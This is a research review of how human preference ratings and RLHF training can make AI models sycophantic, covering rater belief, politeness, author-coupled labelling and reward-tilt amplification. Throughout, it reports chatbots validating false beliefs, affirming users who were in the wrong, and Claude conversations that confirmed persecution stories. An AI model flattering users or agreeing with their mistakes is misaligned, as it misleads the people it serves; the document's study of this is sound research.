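*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023), an older comparison of crowdworkers with better-educated raters, gives some idea of how well false answers can do when neither the rater nor the user already believes them. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions and put deliberate flaws into some of the answers. For a question about coping with stress, the answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. Raters can't have already believed in Floga, and the user had stated no view for an answer to agree with.

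Wu and Aji collected 5,280 comparisons from 377 crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk. Twenty people they call experts also judged 200 of the pairs. Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Elo works like the Bradley–Terry rule on a different scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

| Type of answer | Crowd rating | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
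| One minor factual error, about 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

These ratings imply that the crowd would prefer a correct answer to one with major errors only 59% of the time, counting a tie as half a win, compared with 83% for the experts. The crowd would even prefer a long answer with major errors to a short correct one 58% of the time, compared with 31% for the experts. A single minor error, such as a wrong number, hardly affected either group's preferences.

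Wu and Aji required their experts to have a master's degree or higher from an English-speaking country, but the experts were not specialists in the subjects of the questions. The difference between the groups may therefore be due as much to how carefully they worked as to what they knew. Doubting the advice about coffee, for example, takes no special knowledge. Wu and Aji conclude that the crowd did little fact-checking.

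Badly wrong answers could therefore win about 41% of the crowd's votes against correct ones, even when raters had no misconception to share and no user to please. Sharma and colleagues used different questions and answers, so the figure doesn't apply directly to their results. But it means a false answer needs to win a large share of votes before raters' beliefs become the most likely explanation.

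### Do people go easier on claims they already favour?

Some fact-checking research comes closer to measuring raters' beliefs, because it records their political views. Draws, La Barbera and colleagues tested whether people overrate the truth of a claim when they support its goal in *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks* (2022). They had seen a slight trend in older data for workers, especially Republicans, to overrate statements that fitted their politics. They then registered the hypothesis and six others before collecting new data.

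About 300 American crowdworkers completed the new task. Each rated the truth of 11 statements, including two meant to catch careless workers. The other nine came from a set of 180 political statements that professional fact-checkers had already rated. Draws and colleagues compared the workers' ratings with the fact-checkers'.

The earlier trend did not clearly reappear. The researchers tested whether the error changed when the worker's party matched the statement's party, and got a p-value of 0.112. They had planned to require 0.007 because they were testing seven hypotheses. They say they can draw no conclusion either way.

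It was also a weak test of self-agreement. The researchers used workers' party membership as a stand-in for whether they supported each statement's goal, instead of asking them directly. A Democrat may disagree with a particular Democratic claim, and a third of the statements came from Australian politics, where American workers had no party of their own. Someone can also support a claim's goal without believing the claim. A parent might know that the wet-hair warning is false but be glad that children hear it, because it gets them to dress warmly.

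Draws and colleagues measured how much workers liked the person who had made each statement, and found that the more they liked the person, the more they overrated the statement's truth. The correlation was 0.25, a modest effect that accounts for about 6% of the variation in the errors. More confident workers also made somewhat larger errors, so a rater's certainty that answer B is wrong is not evidence that she is well informed.

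Findings from other crowdsourcing research are mixed. Draws and colleagues cite an earlier study in which workers' political background was the main source of bias in their truth ratings. But *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023), a doctoral thesis that brings together several such studies, concludes that non-experts' truth ratings often agree with experts'.

Newer experiments with chatbots suggest that people accept corrections of claims they had trusted. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans rated how much they trusted eight political headlines, half of them false, then asked a chatbot about each headline and rated the headline again. One chatbot drew mainly on left-leaning news sites and took a left-leaning view, and another did the same on the right. When a chatbot correctly called a headline false, trust in it fell by about 0.8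 points on a five-point scale, and the drop was similar whether participants saw the chatbot as politically close to them or distant.

Self-agreement would predict that people resist the correction of a false headline that suits their politics. He et al. report this effect in the second of their two experiments, writing that trust fell less for false headlines that suited the reader. But their regression coefficient for political distance is positive (0.157), which under their definitions means that trust fell less for headlines *far* from the reader's politics. That would also be plausible, because readers who distrusted a headline from the start had little trust to lose. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the result can't count as evidence for either side.

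Their second experiment also suggests that people can accept a correction without preferring it. Participants saw examples of each chatbot's news sources, then chose which chatbot to use. Among liberals, 89% chose the left-leaning chatbot, and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Politics can't explain all of the liberals' choices, since 75% of moderates also chose the left-leaning chatbot. Yet participants in the first experiment had accepted corrections from either chatbot. A preference label records only the choice, so it would miss what a rater learned from answer B about viruses causing colds if she clicked A because she liked it better.

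The chatbots were also persuasive when they were wrong. When a chatbot called a true headline false, trust in that headline fell by about one point. Similarly, a rater who knows the truth about colds might lose confidence in it while reading a persuasive answer A. A researcher who asks about beliefs only after the comparison could then mistake a persuaded rater for one who already believed the falsehood.

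Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, recorded students' beliefs before they saw a chatbot's answers, which is the right time to measure them. They gave 24 undergraduates two faulty machine-learning programs to repair, one with a chatbot that tended to validate their mistakes and the other with a chatbot that tended to correct them. Before and after each task, the students rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (confident it is false) to 100 (confident it is true), and afterwards they also rated each chatbot.

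One student believed that a model with only six features could not be overfitting (fitting its training examples too closely to work well on new ones). The correcting chatbot rightly rejected this theory. The student ignored its advice, kept believing the theory, and gave the chatbot a low score for reliability because it had insisted that the model was overfitting. In this example of self-agreement, the student sincerely marked down an accurate answer as inaccurate. In the interview, though, the student agreed that this chatbot focused more on "truth and reality".

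The other students' ratings do not suggest that this reaction was typical. On average, the two chatbots scored about the same for reliability, helpfulness and enjoyment. If people generally rated a chatbot lower for contradicting their mistakes, the correcting one should have scored lower. But the students didn't rate it higher either, even though they achieved 49% of the possible improvement in the programs with its help, compared with 5% with the validating chatbot. Half of them noticed no difference between the two.

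Bo and colleagues studied only 24 students, so they could easily have missed a small drop in ratings for correct answers. The students also rated each chatbot as a whole after 10 to 15 minutes of use, during which many of their messages contained no misconception. Although the study recorded the students' beliefs, it did not have anyone compare two answers. Sharma and colleagues collected such comparisons without recording what the raters believed.

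### How many believers does it take?

If researchers had both kinds of data, they could split the raters by belief and see how each group votes. Suppose that raters who believe the wet-hair story choose answer A 90% of the time and all other raters choose it 30% of the time. (These are made-up figures for illustration.) If half the raters are believers, A wins 60% of the votes, halfway between 90% and 30%. For any share of believers $q$,

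$$P(\text{a rater chooses } A)=0.9q+0.3(1-q)=0.3+0.6q$$

This exceeds 50% when $q$ is greater than one third. A can therefore win a majority of the votes even if only a minority of raters hold the false belief it repeats, because nearly all of those raters choose A, and some of the others choose it for its style or by mistake.

The share of believers needed for A to win a majority depends heavily on how often the other raters choose A. If they chose it only 10% of the time, half the raters would have to be believers. If they chose it 41% of the time, as Wu and Aji's ratings imply for their crowd raters judging badly wrong answers, fewer than one in five would be enough. Careless or uninformed raters therefore increase the influence of misinformed ones.

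Taking a majority vote among several raters doesn't necessarily help, because although voting can filter out scattered mistakes, it amplifies any that many raters share. If no raters share the user's mistake, each has a 30% chance of choosing answer A, and A wins a vote among five raters 16% of the time. If half the raters share it, the chance per rater is 60%, and A wins 68% of the time.

A researcher can't detect this split from the total alone, since social comfort could also give A 60% of the votes. A researcher who knows what each rater believes can use the gap between 90% and 30% as a first estimate of self-agreement.

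Self-agreement, the tendency of raters to prefer answers that match their own beliefs, can also work against sycophancy. If few raters share a user's mistake, it makes most of them more likely to vote for the correction. It favors sycophantic answers only when raters tend to make the same mistakes as the users.

### What if the rater wrote the message?

In author-coupled labelling, people rate the answers to their own messages, so the rater always shares the user's mistake. For example, a user who sincerely writes that wet hair causes colds rates the two replies as someone who believes it. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that author-coupled labelling produces more sycophantic reward models and assistants than independent labelling.

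Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if self-agreement contributes much to the bias, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the message also labels the answers. A different rater would not automatically share the user's belief. Shapira and colleagues' experiments use publicly available reward models and do not compare the two ways of labelling.

The made-up rates from the wet-hair example show how large the difference could be. The table assumes that authors choose the agreeing answer 90% of the time, like other believers, and that independent raters are a random sample of the population.

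| Share of the population that holds the false belief | Agreeing answer's share of votes from independent raters | Agreeing answer's share of votes from authors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 90% |
| 33% | 50% | 90% |
| 50% | 60% | 90% |
| 90% | 84% | 90% |

Independent labelling would make a large difference for an unusual misconception and almost none for one that nearly everybody holds. An experiment on popular myths alone could therefore find little support for the conjecture, while an experiment on fringe theories could overstate the problem in ordinary use.

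Several things could make the real difference smaller. A paid rater who invents messages for a task may not believe what she types, so the conjecture applies better to people who vote on answers to their own real questions. Someone who asks about wet hair may also already have doubts, and could be easier to persuade than a stranger who has never questioned the story. Users also know things about their own situation that strangers don't, so they will notice if an answer recommends a remedy they have already tried, even if they didn't mention it.

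Even if author-coupled labels turned out to be more sycophantic, self-agreement might not be the cause. Authors may also choose the answer that agrees with them out of embarrassment, and simply comparing authors with strangers would not separate the two causes.

A better experiment would separate the effect of having written a message from the effect of sharing the belief in it. Researchers could ask several hundred people how sure they are about a long list of true and false claims. About a week later, each person would write to an assistant, in their own words, about a few claims they believe, some of them false. For each message, the researchers would prepare one answer that agrees and one that disagrees, matched for length, detail and tone. The writer would choose between the two answers, and so would strangers who share the belief, strangers who reject it and strangers who are unsure.

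Suppose that, when the belief is false, authors choose the agreeing answer 90% of the time, strangers who share the belief 80%, strangers who are unsure 50%, and strangers who reject it 20%. The 60-point gap between strangers who share the belief and strangers who reject it would suggest self-agreement, because neither group has a personal stake in the message. The 10-point gap between authors and like-minded strangers would be the extra effect of having written the message, including any embarrassment. If the first gap were small and the second large, self-agreement would be a poor explanation, even though authors' labels would still be more biased than strangers'. Detecting a difference as small as 60% versus 50% would take about 390 independent judgments in each group.

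The researchers should also include messages that state true beliefs, to see whether strangers who think those beliefs are false favour the answer that wrongly contradicts the user.

Raters who believe a myth may differ from those who don't in other ways, such as how carefully they read. To separate the effect of belief from these differences, researchers could give a randomly chosen half of the raters a short, reliable explanation of the facts a few days before they compare answers. If that half then chose fewer false answers than the other half, the change in belief would be the likely cause, since the explanation was assigned by chance.

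Shapira and colleagues make a claim about models as well as raters, so the researchers would also need to train models. They could train one reward model on the choices of the people who wrote the messages and another on the choices of an ordinary mix of strangers, using the same messages and answers for both. They would then measure each model's reward tilt, which is how much higher it scores agreeing answers than correcting ones, on new messages that contain false beliefs. They would also train one assistant against each reward model and count how often each assistant went along with a mistake. The conjecture predicts that the message writers' labels would produce a larger tilt and a more sycophantic assistant.

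## Do raters reward answers that avoid social discomfort?

A rater who knows that viruses cause colds may still choose answer A to avoid social discomfort. Answer B tells a woman with a sore throat that she is wrong about her own illness, which the rater may find unkind.

In most of the recent experiments, people gave higher ratings to chatbots that took their side than to chatbots that challenged them. Making an ordinary chatbot even more flattering did not raise its ratings. Nearly everyone in these experiments rated their own conversation, so the results are better evidence about users who vote on their own chats than about paid raters who judge other people's.

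### Face, politeness and bad news

In his 1955 essay *On Face-Work*, the sociologist Erving Goffman described how people in conversation present an image of themselves, for example as sensible or well informed, and feel embarrassed when something contradicts it. He called this image "face" and argued that people normally protect one another's face as well as their own.

Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson built a theory of polite speech on this idea in their book *Politeness* (1987). They split face into two wishes. Positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face is the wish to act freely without pressure from others. Correcting someone mainly threatens her positive face, while telling her what to do threatens her negative face. Brown and Levinson propose that a speaker judges how serious a threat is by adding up three things:

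$$W = D + P + R$$

Here $D$ is the social distance between the two people, $P$ is the listener's power over the speaker, and $R$ is how serious their culture considers this kind of act. The larger the total $W$, the more the speaker softens the message. A speaker who wants to correct the wet-hair belief has five options, from the bluntest to the most cautious:

- Say it plainly: "That's a myth."
- Add warmth: "Lots of us grew up hearing that, but colds come from viruses."
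- Hedge: "It might be worth considering that a virus was responsible."
- Hint: "Colds spread easily when people spend time indoors together."
- Leave it out, and recommend a good hairdryer.

The first three answers all correct the user. A rater who values politeness therefore doesn't have to reward a false answer if one of the answers shown is a tactful correction. If the only correction is blunt, she has to choose between politeness and accuracy.

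The formula also suggests that social comfort should matter most when disagreement is most embarrassing. Hearing that you treated your girlfriend badly is much more embarrassing than hearing that you are wrong about wet hair, so $R$ is much larger. This fits the votes in Chatbot Arena, where the preference for answers that agree with the user was strongest for invalid moral claims.

People also dislike delivering bad news. In *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970), Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser asked participants to pass a message to another person, and found them more willing to pass on good news than bad. They named this the MUM effect, for keeping "mum about undesirable messages". Charles Bond and Evan Anderson studied why it happens in *The Reluctance to Transmit Bad News* (1987). Their participants hesitated before telling someone about a failed test only when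 that person could see them.

A paid rater doesn't deliver the answer herself, and the user never learns how she voted, so the usual reluctance to deliver bad news may hardly affect her. She could still choose the answer that spares the user embarrassment because she thinks a good assistant should be polite. A user who rates answers to her own message has a more direct reason to choose it, since the other answer makes her look foolish. These motives may differ a lot in strength, and a paid rater might even dislike flattery that the user enjoys.

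### Ratings of advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with ELEPHANT, tested how people respond to sycophantic advice in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants read one of four conflicts adapted from Reddit posts and imagined being the writer. Reddit users had judged all four writers to be in the wrong, but participants didn't know this. Each participant then read one reply, which either affirmed the writer's behaviour or disapproved of it. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the researchers had told the disapproving AI to stay polite.

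In the third experiment, 800 participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half had a chatbot that affirmed what they had done, and half had one that did not.

Participants rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. On a seven-point scale, the differences were 0.64 and 0.90 points in the two experiments with imagined conflicts and 0.46 points in the live chats. People who received affirmation also trusted the AI 6% to 9% more in the first and third experiments, and were about 13% more willing to use it again. In the live chats, they were 25% more convinced they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

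These differences are reliable but modest. The margin of error for the live chats implies that individual quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random rating from the affirming group would be higher than a random rating from the other group about 59% of the time. This is only a rough guide to pairwise preferences, because no participant saw both versions. Seeing them side by side might make the flattery more appealing or more obvious.

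The experiments also don't separate social comfort from self-agreement. Someone who already thinks she was right in a quarrel will see an affirming answer as more accurate. Cheng and colleagues found signs of this in participants' comments, which often called the affirming AI "objective", "fair" or "honest".

It is also unclear whether participants liked the affirmation or disliked the disapproval, because the study had no neutral condition. The researchers left one out after finding that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval.

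### Three chatbots and a choice

Another team did include a neutral chatbot. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, report five studies of people who asked AI for personal advice. In the last, 500 people each described a situation in their own lives and discussed it briefly with each of three chatbots. One supported the user's views, one stayed impartial and one challenged them. All three ran on the same model, GPT-4o, and the researchers labelled them only A, B and C. Participants then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to.

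The supportive chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The published test statistic implies that the other two received 25% and 20%, but doesn't show which received more. The Bradley–Terry rule, extended to three options, assumes that removing one option doesn't change the ratio between the other two options' shares. On that assumption, the supportive chatbot would win about 69% of direct comparisons with one rival and about 73% with the other.

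Participants also explained their choices. Those who chose the supportive chatbot were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging one to say that it was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity.

The reasons suggest social comfort more than agreement with one's own beliefs. Someone who chose a chatbot because it confirmed her beliefs would presumably think its advice was good. But people don't always know why they prefer something. They were also asked which chatbot they wanted to keep talking to, and a person might enjoy talking to one chatbot but still mark another's answer as better.

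Two of the other studies cast doubt on that separation. In one, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the supportive or the neutral chatbot. They rated the supportive one much higher for recognising their strengths (by 0.73 standard deviations) and for emotional support (0.54), but about the same for information and practical advice. But in a three-week study with 1,364 people, participants who had the supportive chatbot rated their conversations as more helpful than those who had the neutral or challenging one. If people call a conversation helpful partly because they felt understood, asking raters for the more "helpful" answer won't keep social comfort out of the labels.

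For the three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics in which the user was doing something questionable, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so it was often doubtful that the user deserved support. In the choice study, people chose their own situations, and nobody recorded whether they deserved agreement. Some of the 54.6% may have sensibly preferred a chatbot that agreed with a good plan.

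### More flattery than usual earns nothing extra

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared the default GPT-5.4-mini, which had no special instructions, with three versions instructed to be less or more sycophantic. The "objective" version had to put accuracy above agreement while staying respectful, the mildly sycophantic version had to be supportive and criticise gently, and the strongly sycophantic version had to agree even at the expense of facts.

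The researchers first ran the four versions through standard tests, including one in which a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer to a factual question. The researchers then had 200 people each discuss three topics with one version: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants then rated the chatbot on five-point scales. The last two columns show how many points each version scored above the objective one, after statistical adjustment.

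| Version | Accuracy after pushback | Answers that validated the user | Lead over objective: respect | Lead over objective: satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 82% | 50% | – | – |
| Default | 60% | 78% | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 45% | 94% | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 9% | 94% | 0.81 | 0.52 |

Participants found the objective version clearly less respectful and less satisfying than any other version, and trusted it about half a point less than the default. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default on any of these ratings.

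The accuracy figures come from factual questions, but participants discussed matters of opinion and never saw the chatbot get a fact wrong, so their ratings don't show that they preferred inaccurate answers. They may have disliked having the chatbot argue with them about plastics. In 14% of discussions with the objective version, participants became less confident in their opinion, compared with 4% for the default. That loss of confidence may have been uncomfortable, although the study didn't test whether it lowered the ratings.

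The study detected no effect from extra sycophancy, but with only about 50 raters per version, it could have missed a difference of a quarter of a point. The default version's average satisfaction was also already 4.41 out of 5, which left little room for a higher score.

A much larger experiment found the same thing without these two problems. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger or how to divide an investment. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then discussed some decisions with an ordinary chatbot and others with one given an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. They did not know which version they had. The extra instruction raised the share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the participant's leaning from 62% to 77%.

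Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly lower on five-point scales, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 points for enjoyment. They asked for the same chatbot again about 65% of the time, and 1.5 percentage points less often after the more sycophantic version, though this last difference could easily be chance. These effects are tiny. Switching the underlying model from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5.2 changed the usefulness rating almost three times as much. But with about 10,000 conversations, the estimates are precise enough to rule out any noticeable reward for the extra flattery.

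The decisions may explain part of this. They were tasks from earlier economics research, not problems from the participants' own lives, so participants had little pride at stake. Many tasks also paid a bonus for a good choice, which gave participants a good reason to want information. In Brown and Levinson's terms, $R$ was small. The same people might react differently to a chatbot that took their side in a divorce.

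Conlon and Schwardmann also never tested a chatbot that was less agreeable than the default. They point out that their result doesn't mean people dislike sycophancy, since ordinary chatbots may already be about as sycophantic as people want. This would predict the pattern in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026), where ratings of trust and perceived competence rose and then fell across five levels of validation.

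This also helps reconcile the positive and null results. In the live chats run by Cheng and colleagues, the affirming chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did, so the experiment compared roughly ordinary behaviour with much less agreeable behaviour. Naveed and Fain's comparison, in which the default version scored higher than the objective one, covers the same part of the range of agreeableness. Ratings rise between a challenging chatbot and an ordinary one, then level off or fall slightly as agreeableness increases further. A developer who collects labels on pairs of already agreeable answers might therefore see little reward for more agreement, while any answer that openly challenges the user would tend to lose.

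### Thumbs-up for conversations that may do harm

People in experiments know that researchers are watching, but Anthropic also has ratings from ordinary users, who can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down in its Claude app. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 of these rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025. An AI classifier looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning they might leave a user with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that don't reflect the user's own values. Examples include Claude confirming a user's story of persecution, calling a user's partner "toxic", and writing intimate messages that the user sends word for word.

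Users gave all three kinds of conversation a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average when users showed signs of having actually adopted a false belief, but well below average when they showed signs of having acted on the AI's advice or judgment against their own values. In the latter conversations, users often expressed regret. One user, for example, sent a message the AI had written and then said "it wasn't me". A rating can thus depend on whether the user discovers the problem before rating the conversation.

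This is weaker evidence about sycophancy than it first appears. Sycophantic validation was the most common way conversations risked distorting a user's beliefs, but a ready-made message to a boyfriend isn't necessarily sycophantic, and a user who asks for one and gets it has an obvious reason to click thumbs-up. Most users never rate anything, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. The researchers also couldn't know how the same users would have rated a more challenging answer. They did find the same pattern across all subject areas, so the pattern isn't just due to people who ask for code complaining more about faulty answers.

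### Is it the tone or the agreement?

If raters object to the tone of corrections, developers could keep the facts and write them more kindly, but even the kindest correction will lose to answer A if raters want agreement. Most of these studies changed tone and agreement together, so they can't separate the two effects. Naveed and Fain say they can't tell whether participants disliked the disagreement itself or how the objective version expressed it.

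A few experiments come closer to separating warmth from affirmation. In their first experiment, with 804 people, Cheng and colleagues wrote each reply in two styles, one warm and human-like and the other neutral and machine-like. Affirmation raised the quality ratings, but style made no significant difference to them, so warmth did not make up for disapproval. The one exception was moral trust, the belief that the AI has integrity, which affirmation increased less when the style was warm. This result only just reached statistical significance.

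Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, found a stronger version of this exception. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either moved towards the user's opinion or kept presenting both sides, and either praised the user or used a neutral tone. When the tone was neutral, moving towards the user's view made the chatbot seem more authentic and increased trust. When the chatbot also praised the user, moving towards their view made it seem less authentic and more eager to please, and reduced trust.

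A rater comparing answers might react in the same way. She may not notice any flattery in an answer that simply accepts the user's claim that wet hair caused the cold, but she may become suspicious if the answer also praises the user's "brilliant insight." Plain agreement would then be the form of sycophancy that preference labels reward most reliably, and it is also the hardest to spot.

Ibrahim and colleagues gave all three chatbots the same instructions on tone and changed only how the chatbots responded to the user's views. This is evidence that agreement was the cause, but it isn't conclusive. To make the neutral chatbot, the researchers deleted any remaining validating phrases in a second step. A phrase such as "your frustration makes sense" expresses agreement and also affects tone, so the supportive chatbot probably sounded warmer even though its tone instructions were the same.

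Experiments on political views point to a similar mixture. Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, report that people enjoyed talking to a sycophantic chatbot because it validated them, and that their attitudes became more extreme because it presented a one-sided selection of facts. People also saw the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased. This perception is a problem for fixing the labels with better instructions, because a rater told to reward fairness could sincerely choose the answer that flatters her.

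The experiments suggest that agreement matters even when the style stays the same, and that obvious praise can backfire. But Cheng and colleagues' warm style was informal and emotional, which is different from being tactful. None of these experiments compared a blunt correction of a false belief with a tactful one, so we don't know whether "Lots of us grew up hearing that, but..." would be enough to make raters prefer answer B.

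### Would a stranger rate the same way?

People chose between alternatives only in the three-chatbot study, and they rated replies about situations they hadn't experienced only in the experiments with imagined conflicts. In the other studies, people rated their own conversations one at a time, after discussing their views or problems. This is close to author-coupled labelling and resembles voting in Chatbot Arena or giving a thumbs-up in an app. The results fit the conjecture that author-coupled labels are more sycophantic than independent ones, but they can't confirm it without a comparison group of strangers.

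The imagined conflicts offer a hint about how people rate replies to strangers. Affirmation raised quality ratings by 0.64 and 0.90 points in those conflicts, compared with 0.46 points among people discussing their own, so people evidently don't need a personal stake to prefer an affirming reply. The two settings are hard to compare, though, because one used a single written reply to a carefully chosen dilemma and the other used a long conversation about whatever conflict the participant remembered. The researchers also asked participants to answer from the point of view of the dilemma's author. OpenAI's raters had a similar job when they had to infer what a user wanted, and they might have taken on the user's discomfort too. A rater who judges only whether the advice is good has less reason to do so.

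Other evidence suggests that strangers can be quite willing to see someone criticised. Cheng and colleagues also collected human replies to about 3,000 requests for personal advice. Among the replies that clearly took a position, only 39% endorsed what the person had done or planned to do, and AI models endorsed it far more often. The human replies were written by professional advice columnists or were the answers Reddit users had voted to the top, according to the paper's preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The voters were strangers to the person asking, and candid answers still did well with them. But people who read such forums may enjoy frank judgments more than most, and nobody compared the top-voted replies with those that got fewer votes.

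The 2023 misconception experiment also gives some evidence that, on factual questions, raters are not strongly motivated to spare the user's feelings. Its raters, who were strangers to the user, tended to prefer the correction even though the researchers had made the agreeing answers unusually persuasive. If the motive had been strong, the agreeing answers should have won more often, at least on easy myths that most raters knew to be false. A weaker motive could still tip close decisions, and the researchers did not design the answers to vary in tact.

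To measure social comfort directly, researchers need raters who know that the user is wrong. This is easy to arrange with strangers, but people rating replies to their own messages usually believe what they wrote. Researchers could have people answer quiz questions and explain their reasoning to a chatbot, then show them the correct answers with convincing evidence. Those who accept that they were mistaken would compare replies to their original message. They no longer hold the false belief, so if they prefer a reply that repeats it, agreement is not the reason. Strangers who also know the correct answer would judge the same replies for comparison.

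Each message would have three replies of similar length: one that agrees, one that corrects bluntly and one that corrects tactfully. Suppose informed strangers choose the agreeing reply over the blunt correction 25% of the time, but over the tactful one only 10% of the time. The 15-point difference would show how much tone matters to strangers. If the people who wrote the messages choose the agreeing reply over the tactful correction 30% of the time, 20 points more often than strangers do, that would suggest they are protecting their own face, since both groups know the facts and see the same words.

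## How does a bias in the labels become a behaviour of the model?

The training data record only that a rater chose answer A, not whether she believed it or wanted to spare the user's feelings. Shapira and colleagues worked out how such choices affect the assistant. Biased choices can bias the reward model, so that it scores agreeing answers above correcting ones when the user is wrong. Training against those scores then makes the assistant agree more often. The increase depends on the size of the reward model's bias, how often the assistant agreed to begin with, and how strongly training favours high scores. A mild preference among raters can become a strong habit in the assistant, but under some conditions the same process makes it less sycophantic.

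### From votes to a reward tilt

Suppose a developer collects many answers to the message about wet hair, some agreeing with the user and others correcting her. When raters compare two agreeing answers, the reward model learns which of them is better, perhaps the one with clearer advice about rest. It can learn whether agreeing is better than correcting only from pairs with one answer of each kind.

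Shapira and colleagues summarise the mixed pairs for a prompt in one number. For each pair, they take the share of raters $p$ who choose the agreeing answer and convert it to log-odds. They then average over all the mixed pairs:

$$B=\text{average of }\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The log-odds are 0 when raters split evenly, 0.405 when 60% choose the agreeing answer, and 2.94 when 95% do. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, they are also the score gap that reproduces the votes. If the rule fits raters' choices, $B$ equals the average score of the agreeing answers minus the average score of the corrections, which is the reward tilt. If agreement wins 60% of the votes on every mixed pair, the tilt is 0.405. $B$ uses only the vote totals for each pair, so it is the same whether all raters lean slightly towards agreement or a group of believers outvotes the rest, as long as the totals are the same.

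The statistic describes a preference for answers that agree with the user, whichever side of a debate the user takes. Raters might favour the agreeing answer both when one user supports a new tax and when another opposes it. Balancing a dataset so that both sides of every dispute appear equally often would therefore not remove this bias.

### From a reward tilt to more agreement

Optimisation pressure, written $\beta$, sets how much high scores count in training against the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If training finds the best possible compromise, the result has an exact form:

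$$\text{new probability of an answer}\;\propto\;\text{old probability}\times e^{\beta r}$$

Here $r$ is the answer's score. Each answer's old probability is multiplied by a weight that grows with its score, and the results are then rescaled to add up to 1. Agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have above-average weights. Shapira and colleagues' first theorem states this as a covariance, with $A$ equal to 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correction:

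$$\text{change in the rate of agreement}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(A,\,e^{\beta r})}{\text{average of }e^{\beta r}}$$

Both the covariance and the average are over the answers the starting model would write. Sycophancy rises on a prompt containing a false belief if and only if this covariance is positive.

If all agreeing answers have one score and all corrections have a score 0.405 lower, each unit of pressure multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.405}=1.5$, the same ratio as the raters' 60-to-40 split. A model that agrees 40% of the time starts with odds of 40 to 60. At pressure 1 the odds become 60 to 60, so it agrees half the time. At pressure 3 they become 135 to 60, so it agrees 69% of the time.

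| Agreement before training | Pressure 1 | Pressure 3 | Pressure 5 | Pressure 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 6% | 13% | 54% |
| 40% | 50% | 69% | 84% | 97% |
| 80% | 86% | 93% | 97% | over 99% |

The raters' preference is the same in every row. At pressure 3, it raises agreement with the false belief by 29 points for the model that started at 40% and by about 4 points for the one that started at 2%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification effectively disappears when the starting model is confident enough in the facts to answer the same way whatever the user believes. The table suggests this holds only at moderate pressure, since the model that started at 2% agrees more than half the time at pressure 10. A model that started at 0% would stay there at any pressure, because the weight multiplies the starting probability.

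Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, used the same formula to study differences of taste. They point out that if 51% of raters prefer one answer and developers remove the penalty for drifting, the best-scoring policy is to give that answer every time. They call the near-disappearance of minority preferences "preference collapse". With the penalty, the outcome also depends on the starting model. At pressure 1, an answer's new share is proportional to its old share times the share of raters the reward model predicts will choose it, so an answer that starts at 40% and gets 60% of the vote ends at 50%. Training is sure to reproduce any split among the raters only if the pressure is exactly 1 and the starting model was evenly divided. For a factual question, even a perfect match would be a poor result, because with a 60–40 split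 the assistant would still tell six users in ten that wet hair had caused their colds.

It is hard to say where commercial training falls in the table. Xiao and colleagues ran experiments at settings equivalent to pressures of 1, 2 and 10 (their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one used here). But a given pressure has more effect when the reward model's scores are more spread out, and developers often stop before training reaches the optimum.

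### Choosing the best of several answers

A developer can also select for high scores without further training by using best-of-$N$ selection, in which the assistant writes $N$ answers and the user sees the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues prove that this increases agreement with the user when agreeing answers are more likely, on average, to outscore the other $N-1$ answers than corrections are.

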